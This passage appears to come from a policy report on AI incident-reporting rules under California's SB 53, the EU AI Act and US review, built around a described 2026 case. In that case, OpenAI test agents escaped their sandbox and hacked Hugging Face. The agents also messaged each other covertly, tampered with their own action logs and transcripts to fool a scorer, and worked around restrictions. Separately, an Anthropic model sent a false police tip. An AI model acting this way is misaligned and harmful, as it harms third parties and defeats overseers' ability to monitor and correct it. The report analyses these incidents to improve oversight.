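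A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk for partly wrong reasons. That matters because the models are improving. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the same monitoring may not be enough for a more capable model, and the reader would have had too much confidence in that monitoring.

METR could correct this impression only because it knew about the withheld examples. SB 53 gives outside evaluators no right to such material. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties and report the extent to which those parties helped assess a new model, but they can lawfully report no involvement if their framework doesn't promise any. Developers must also keep unredacted versions of what they publish, but the law does not specify who may inspect them.

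Illinois's auditors will have better access, but their task is narrower. An auditor could sign off after confirming that Anthropic had written the report its framework required, without checking whether the monitoring worked. To get something like METR's findings every year, a legislature would have to require auditors to assess the reasoning as well as the procedure. That would cost more, and few organisations could currently do it well.

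### Whether developers can meet the duties

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the Assembly that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. They also argued that a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. The final law partly addresses these concerns by letting developers amend their reports later and basing the fine on the severity of the violation. A 60-day grace period would be reasonable for a missing web address, but it would also let a developer wait to report an incident until someone noticed it hadn't been reported.

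The objection that nobody can yet measure some of the risks is harder to answer. OpenAI's tests of autonomy, for example, are approximate, and its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. SB 53 lets developers choose their own methods, which avoids demanding the impossible but also makes its promises hard to enforce. Lawmakers could require developers to report the limits of each test alongside its result. A statement that a test can no longer distinguish between strong models would be useful to a regulator, and any competent developer could provide it.

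The trade groups also objected to the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The legislature used one anyway to avoid burdening small firms, and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year from January 2027. This is a sensible compromise for paperwork, but it makes less sense for incidents, because a small developer that loses control of a model can do as much harm as a large one, and SB 53 does not fine small developers for failing to report it.

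### Compelled speech

Courts have used the First Amendment to limit Proposition 65's warnings, and it could also affect SB 53. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a law makes companies express opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California ruled against parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

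The dates of a model's release and of an incident are plain facts, but a framework that explains how a company judges the chance of its product killing more than 50 people is closer to an opinion on a disputed subject. A developer that thinks such risks are imaginary could argue that California is forcing it to treat them as real.

There are good replies to this objection. SB 53 lets developers reach their own conclusions, whereas Proposition 65 prescribes a message. A developer may write that it considers the risk negligible if the statement is reasonable and made in good faith. Developers also write about their own products and safety practices, while the social media law required companies to take positions on political controversies. The most sensitive reports go to a state office in confidence, so the law doesn't force developers to address the public in them. The incident reports seem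 fairly safe from the objection, and the published frameworks less so. If a court struck down the framework duty, the rest of the law could survive because its provisions are severable.

### Who can use the information

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". The advocacy group has a point, since SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to delay or restrict a model, whatever a developer's summary reveals. Supporters can reply that the law is meant to inform later laws, though this works only if the information reaches the people who write them.

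SB 53 makes this difficult for the most valuable information. It lets the emergency office and the attorney general share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. That provision does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because national security officials would need to know about surprising results from internal models. Strict secrecy protects against leaks to competitors and attackers, but a secure channel to a few federal experts would add little to that risk.

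The public will learn even less. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, anonymising and combining the details. If developers report few or no incidents, the report may contain almost nothing.

California has so far obtained its largest known body of information about AI incidents through an investigation. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in and other incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

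## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: a reporting duty that was not triggered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. The break-in was the first serious test of the duty to report critical safety incidents under California's SB 53, and state officials concluded that the duty did not apply.

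### What happened, and who knew about it

To measure how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. The models got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

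At first, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible either. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

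Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not allowed to. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service. The leaders who handled that problem did not realise that the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed.

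### Applying the four categories

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois use the same list. Arnold and Llerena applied the list to the break-in soon after OpenAI's announcement. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, so they are easy to rule out.

The first is death or injury caused by someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights, but nobody was hurt. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, but rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials would have cost Hugging Face far less than the law's threshold of $1 billion. The third is death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. OpenAI had lost control, but again nobody was hurt.

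The fourth category, deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, does not require harm. But the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must have shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the deception was arguable, because the agents might simply have used every means available and there was no public evidence that they had tried to hide it. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an analysis that provided such evidence. They told Forlini that the agents had put most of their effort into convincing an automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately, including through "a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions". The deception requirement now looks close to satisfied. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool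 a scoring program, not the people and software monitoring them, but scoring is one way a developer checks on a model.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's was designed to provoke hacking of assigned targets.

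The third requirement is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm, and that a break-in with limited costs falls far short of mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that models are now capable enough for a real loss of control. It would therefore struggle to argue that the incident had shown no extra risk, although its lawyers could argue that the risk had not increased "materially".

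Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He also said that the state had learned about this and similar incidents through voluntary disclosure. Earlier in the hearing, OpenAI's representative had said he could not give a definite legal classification until the company finished its investigation. The state therefore reached its conclusion before OpenAI had finished investigating, and 16 days before the evidence of log tampering became public.

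Officials may also have been working from a simplified version of the law. The hearing's briefing paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), says the duty covers incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed similar thresholds when she questioned Snow, and neither of them mentioned deception. Snow's conclusion may still be right, but he did not explain how his office had dealt with deception, the only category that could have applied.

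### A trigger that requires the answer first

To decide whether it had to report, OpenAI needed to know whether its agents had deceived it and how much more dangerous they were than it had thought. A report is supposed to help the state answer those same questions. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, and METR and Redwood published their findings 22 days later.

Requiring several uncertain things at once makes this worse. Suppose a developer's lawyers think that each of the three requirements is 70% likely to be met, and that the three are independent. The chance that all of them are met is

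0.7^3 ≈ 34%.

A developer that reports only when it probably has to would stay silent, even though each requirement is probably met. If any one of them were enough, the chance that a report is required would be 1 − 0.3^3 ≈ 97%. The gap would be smaller in practice because the requirements overlap, since an agent that deceives its developer is also more dangerous. But the example still supports Arnold and Llerena's view that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but not necessary for one.

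### What a developer has not noticed

SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents, so even a one-hour deadline would not have produced a report during those nine days.

The law could have produced an earlier report if it had covered the warning signs. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, the disclosure period begins when any employee has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If SB 53 worked the same way and covered escapes that hurt nobody, OpenAI would have had until mid-June, nearly four weeks before the break-in, to report what its team saw in late May. Even if the state had done little with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the team had seen and show it to someone senior. OpenAI says its failure to escalate the early signs contributed to the incident.

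OpenAI also had software that reads its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that OpenAI left the software off to avoid a reporting duty, and the duty was so narrow that OpenAI had little reason to. A broader duty that did not also require monitoring would give developers a reason not to monitor, much as a duty to disclose test results can discourage chemical companies from testing.

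### Why OpenAI disclosed it anyway

OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand the attack and to show what models can now do. This may well have been sincere, but staying silent would also have been risky. Hugging Face had already announced the breach, reported it to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists, and it had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The chance of discovery was therefore high, as it was for Cruise, and hiding the incident from a victim still investigating it would have looked far worse than the incident itself.

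Disclosure may also have had some commercial value. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes a statement that a model hacked a company on its own as both an alarming admission and a subtle brag.

OpenAI's record on other incidents is mixed. On 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the break-in, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. But in early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents took over a German website. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the May incident, though it may not have known about it.

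### How much came from others

In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report on the break-in, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages. OpenAI wrote about a quarter of these 151 pages. Page count is a crude measure of OpenAI's contribution, because it also helped with Hugging Face's report and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning.

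The later reports also changed the explanation for the break-in. In July, OpenAI said that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI gave the same explanation in August. The difference matters under SB 53 because tricking the scorer comes closer to deceiving the developer than cheating by stealing answers does.

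The outside investigation was limited. METR (2026) says that three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI, without payment, and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Redwood Research adds that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, although the investigators could indicate whether they thought anything important was missing. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of what its staff knew in May and June and why nobody stopped the tests. A regulator would probably want to investigate those two questions first.

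### Later disclosures

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had told its models they were offline. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found only one more incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

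These incidents would probably not have met California's threshold either. Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done, which would rule out the deception category. Its representative told the August hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so the law would not have covered that model.

Meta also disclosed an incident, but other developers' silence is only weak evidence that they have had none, because Anthropic did not know about its own until it looked. Companies also appear to have had many incidents that they did not announce individually. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 or more losses of control.

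Anthropic disclosed more in October 2026, in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use". Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

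In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

A false tip that nobody acts on does not fit any of SB 53's four categories and would be hard to call a sign of catastrophic risk. But the police had good reason to want to know about it quickly, since a more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, but it does not generally require them to tell the people affected. Such a requirement would impose little burden and would be useful even for events too small to interest a state office.

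### Proposals for a better trigger

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on what the government can learn from an event. Developers would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology, or that exposed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. A regulator could revise the list, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine in two years.

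This would have easily covered the July break-in. The weakness is that the developer knows best what it expected, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting could write in its test plan that agents might try to escape, then say it wasn't surprised when they did.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien make a more concrete proposal, that Congress ask developers how often an internal model has exceeded its authorised limits, for example by escaping a test environment, obtaining credentials it was not given, or disabling its monitoring. They propose this as a question for an inquiry, but exceeding those limits would also work well as a trigger for reports. Developers can often check logs to see whether an agent used a password it was never given, without having to decide what the agent intended. The trigger would also cover near misses, including the unauthorised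 internet access in May.

A better trigger would not guarantee useful reports, because a short summary leaves out most of what a regulator needs. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give officials the power to investigate and demand details. Forlini points out, for example, that OpenAI's August report omits the instructions the company gave its agents. Part of the remedy might be simple if those instructions pushed the agents to succeed by any means, but the incident is more worrying if they were ordinary.

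Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company send a brief notice while it is still containing an incident and a full report once the incident is over. Under this approach, OpenAI could have sent a notice on 20 July without first deciding whether its agents had been deceptive.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that the company defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

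Developers cannot report what they have not noticed, and a duty to monitor addresses that problem. The word "could" would also bring in near misses. But the definition covers only threats to third parties, so it would exclude an episode between 13 and 19 July in which OpenAI's agents also gained full control of one of the company's own research clusters. It would also exclude the false police tip, since sending it did not involve breaking into anything. Monitoring would inform the state only if the law also required developers to report what they found.

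### Cost and over-reporting

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the staff and technology needed to comply (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made a similar argument when it opposed state rules in 2025. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary.

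The objection is stronger against monitoring than against reporting. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay and use a meaningful amount of computing power. A report costs little by comparison, and a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations can afford to write one. Legislators could limit the cost of monitoring by requiring it only for the most capable models, or for tests in which the developer has turned off the usual safeguards.

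Over-reporting is a more serious problem. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Suppose a monitor checked Anthropic's 481 million transcripts and flagged one in every 100,000 as a possible breach of the model's limits. If each flag required a separate report, the state would receive about 4,800 reports, including those on the four real incidents. The EPA had trouble screening many minor disclosures, and a small state office with few AI specialists would probably do worse.

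The state could avoid this by asking for more detail about some incidents than others. A developer might have to report within days if an agent reached an outsider's systems or disabled its monitoring, and otherwise send only a quarterly count of contained escapes, with a few examples. It would also have to say how many tests it had monitored, because otherwise a developer that had stopped monitoring would appear to have the best record.

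## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice: disclosure as the easier way to comply

OpenAI told both Californian and European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, and in Europe it may have had a legal duty to do so. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test and document them and to report serious incidents. Developers can prove that they comply either by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, or by persuading the European Commission, the EU's executive, that their own methods are good enough.

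### What the Act requires

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

According to the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

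Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

SB 53 lets each developer's framework set how much the developer tests, whereas the Act requires providers to test. This requirement removes the simplest form of strategic ignorance, which is not testing at all. A provider can still choose an undemanding test, because "state of the art" means little for dangers that nobody can yet measure well.

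### Arguing that a model is not dangerous enough to count

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it notifies the provider. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a provider cannot delay them by making a weak argument.

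This part of the Act closely fits Karkkainen's idea of a regulatory penalty default, since a provider can avoid the burden by supplying information. Computing power is a crude measure of what a model can do, and the provider has better evidence. But only companies whose models are not among the most advanced can avoid the burden this way. OpenAI could hardly claim that about GPT-6 Astra, so for frontier developers the presumption is in effect a mandatory rule.

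### Signing the Code, or showing something else

The final Code has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. The Commission says that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act and offers signatories more predictability and less administrative work.

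The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the difference in more detail.

| | Provider that signs | Provider that declines |
|---|---|---|
| How it shows compliance | Follows the Code's measures | Reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate |
| What the Commission concentrates on | Whether it keeps to the Code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
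| Follow-up | "Increased trust" | Possibly more requests for information and for access to the model |
| If the Commission fines it | Its commitments under the Code may reduce the fine | No reduction for following the Code |

The Commission suggests that a provider that declines to sign the Code could submit a gap analysis comparing its practices with what the Code recommends. A provider that rejects the Code may therefore still have to go through it measure by measure. A provider can also sign some chapters and lose the benefits only for those it leaves out.

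Signing the Code protects a company less than a true safe harbour would, because it creates no legal presumption that the company complies. The guidelines contrast the Code with the harmonised technical standards that the EU plans to adopt later, which will create that presumption for companies that follow them.

### What signatories report

A signatory with a systemic-risk model sends the AI Office a safety framework and, normally by the time the model reaches the market, a report on the model. The report covers the model's evaluations and safeguards and explains why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. Under the Code, the evaluation results should be for the model "fully elicited", meaning testers must try to draw out everything it can do. Results from a version trained to refuse harmful requests would not be enough.

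The Code also gives deadlines for reporting incidents, which the Act does not. They run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. For the Hugging Face break-in, reported as a breach, the deadline would have been 25 July, ten days earlier than SB 53's.

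### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign the Code.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission denies that the Code goes beyond the Act. Kaplan had a point insofar as the Code turns "without undue delay" into a fixed number of days, but a provider that dislikes the number can decline to sign the Code and defend a different number.

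xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions overreached. The chapter it accepted is the one that asks for the most information about dangerous capabilities. Safety reports go to the AI Office in confidence, while information about training data can help copyright owners sue. xAI's choice suggests that a company minds disclosure less when the recipient is a regulator that keeps it secret.

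### Does declining cost more?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the Office holds everyone to roughly the same standard, a provider that declines to sign mainly takes on the extra work of explaining how it complies.

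There are some signs that companies that stay away from regulators face more formal demands for information. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, and that the questions on copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Letting companies avoid a formal request by talking informally resembles a penalty default more than the Code does.

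But signing the Code has not protected OpenAI or Anthropic from scrutiny. Both volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Meta, which refused to sign, also disclosed an incident in 2026, yet press reports of possible investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents may differ too much for a fair comparison, but nothing public shows that Meta has faced consequences for refusing.

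The possible reduction in fines is also worth less than it sounds. Take a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, which could face a fine of up to 3%, or €600 million. Suppose it thinks it has a 2% chance of receiving the maximum fine and that following the Code would reduce the fine by a quarter. The reduction is then worth

0.02 × €600 million × 0.25 = €3 million.

If a provider expected the copyright chapter to raise its legal costs by more than that, it would need another reason to sign, such as avoiding the gap analysis.

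The Code also fits Karkkainen's theory poorly because providers have to disclose information whether or not they sign. Under Proposition 65, a company can escape the burden by supplying evidence, whereas a provider that declines the Code mostly faces demands for more evidence. The Commission might even learn more from a careful gap analysis, which has to argue that the provider's methods work, than from a signatory's report that it followed the usual methods. The Code is better understood as a standard form that saves work for providers and the regulator. It becomes a penalty default only if the AI Office makes compliance noticeably harder for providers that decline.

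### A serious incident, read narrowly or by its purpose

The Code may matter most for incident reporting, because the Act's own duty to report incidents is uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces this uncertainty to the definition of a serious incident. Legislators first wrote the Act for AI systems, meaning products with a particular use. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared, but never adapted the definition to cover them.

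An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks the Hugging Face break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property. For AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. On this narrow reading, OpenAI had no duty to report.

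The purposive reading starts from the duty's purpose, which is to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks. The EU's Court of Justice considers a provision's aims and context as well as its wording. The Commission's guidelines follow this approach and count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model" as serious incidents. One of their examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. It also finds signs that this breach was serious: about 1,200 agents were involved, roughly 700 of them joined the attack, and some faked their own transcripts.

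The purposive reading makes better sense of the law, but the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court can settle the meaning. A company facing a fine would argue that it should not be punished for failing to report something outside the Act's definition. That argument would be harder for a signatory to make, because the Code commits it to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Signing therefore gives the Commission a reporting commitment it might otherwise lack.

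The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents might have helped, but it covers only high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out. LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm that attacks by models count as serious incidents, and to include near misses that indicate a material increase in systemic risk. Confirming that attacks count would be simple, but the proposal on near misses would bring in the "materially increased" risk test that LawAI criticises in California's law. A list of observable events would be easier to apply.

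### Models that are not on the market

The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

LawAI answers this problem by pointing to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI released on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. Because the definition covers indirect causes, Sol could trigger the duty, and a report that left out the model mainly responsible would hardly contain the "relevant information" that the Act requires. The argument is persuasive for this incident, but it works only because OpenAI happened to be testing the two models together.

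Broader arguments also support applying the Act to internal models. The Act requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd if it didn't cover accidents during those tests. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an exception for purely internal use also does not extend to models with systemic risk. Some lawyers, however, told reporters that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act, which, if correct, would mean that developers owe the EU the least information about their most secret models.

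LawAI says that OpenAI did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software package library RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suggests that doubt about the scope of the duty to report may partly explain this.

### Powers and first uses

Providers of new models have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, while providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

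The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly or refusing access to a model, even if the company was only negligent.

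These penalties are much heavier than California's. By the calculation used for Cruise, if a hidden incident had a 10% chance of discovery, a €600 million fine would make reporting cheaper than hiding for a company that would lose up to about €67 million by reporting. SB 53's maximum fine would do so only for losses up to about $110,000. However, the Commission could impose its maximum fine only if the company had a clear duty to report, and whether that duty covers internal models is disputed.

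The power to demand access also changes the Commission's position. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June. Anthropic had signed the Code, but the Commission could not yet penalise it for refusing.

The break-in tested the new system almost immediately. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, but if Benifei was right, the public learned of the break-in at least as early as the regulator did. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July.

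In October, Virkkunen said the formal requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also convened its scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss models escaping control. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would directly test the research exemption.

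Four months of enforcement have therefore produced many questions and no announced fine for a provider of general-purpose models. That pace is reasonable for a new regulator with difficult evidence to review. Agence Europe reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that only 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety. Cases may also take years. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine and restart that period after certain investigative steps, up to a limit of ten years.

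### Rewarding providers that report

The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a report can still draw the regulator's attention. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident and may soon face a formal investigation over it. Staying silent would probably not have spared it an investigation in that case, but it might in a future case if the victim never notices the attack or cannot identify the attacker.

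LawAI suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, or a softer promise that the AI Office will treat providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Full protection seems too generous when a company's agents have broken into someone else's systems. A published reduction in fines for providers that report promptly would be better. Providers would know what they gain by reporting, which is unclear from an offer of "increased trust", and the Commission could still penalise the poor risk assessment that led to the incident.

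## US pre-release review of AI models: disclosure as the price of market access

The EU can fine a developer that withholds information, but a government can also stop the developer from selling its model. The US federal government began in 2023 with a duty to report. By the summer of 2026 it had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

In an executive order on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold California later adopted. Companies had to describe the training, explain how they protected the model's weights, and hand over their safety test results. They received no permission of any kind in return. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced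 Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### A voluntary review

Trump signed a new order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) covers only models' cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".

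Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The original proposal was for 90 days. Because the public usually gets a model after the partners do, it can wait more than 30 days, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out.

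The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer therefore loses nothing under the order by ignoring the framework. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued that the order had the basic structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory.

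### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

On 12 June, the US government directed Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

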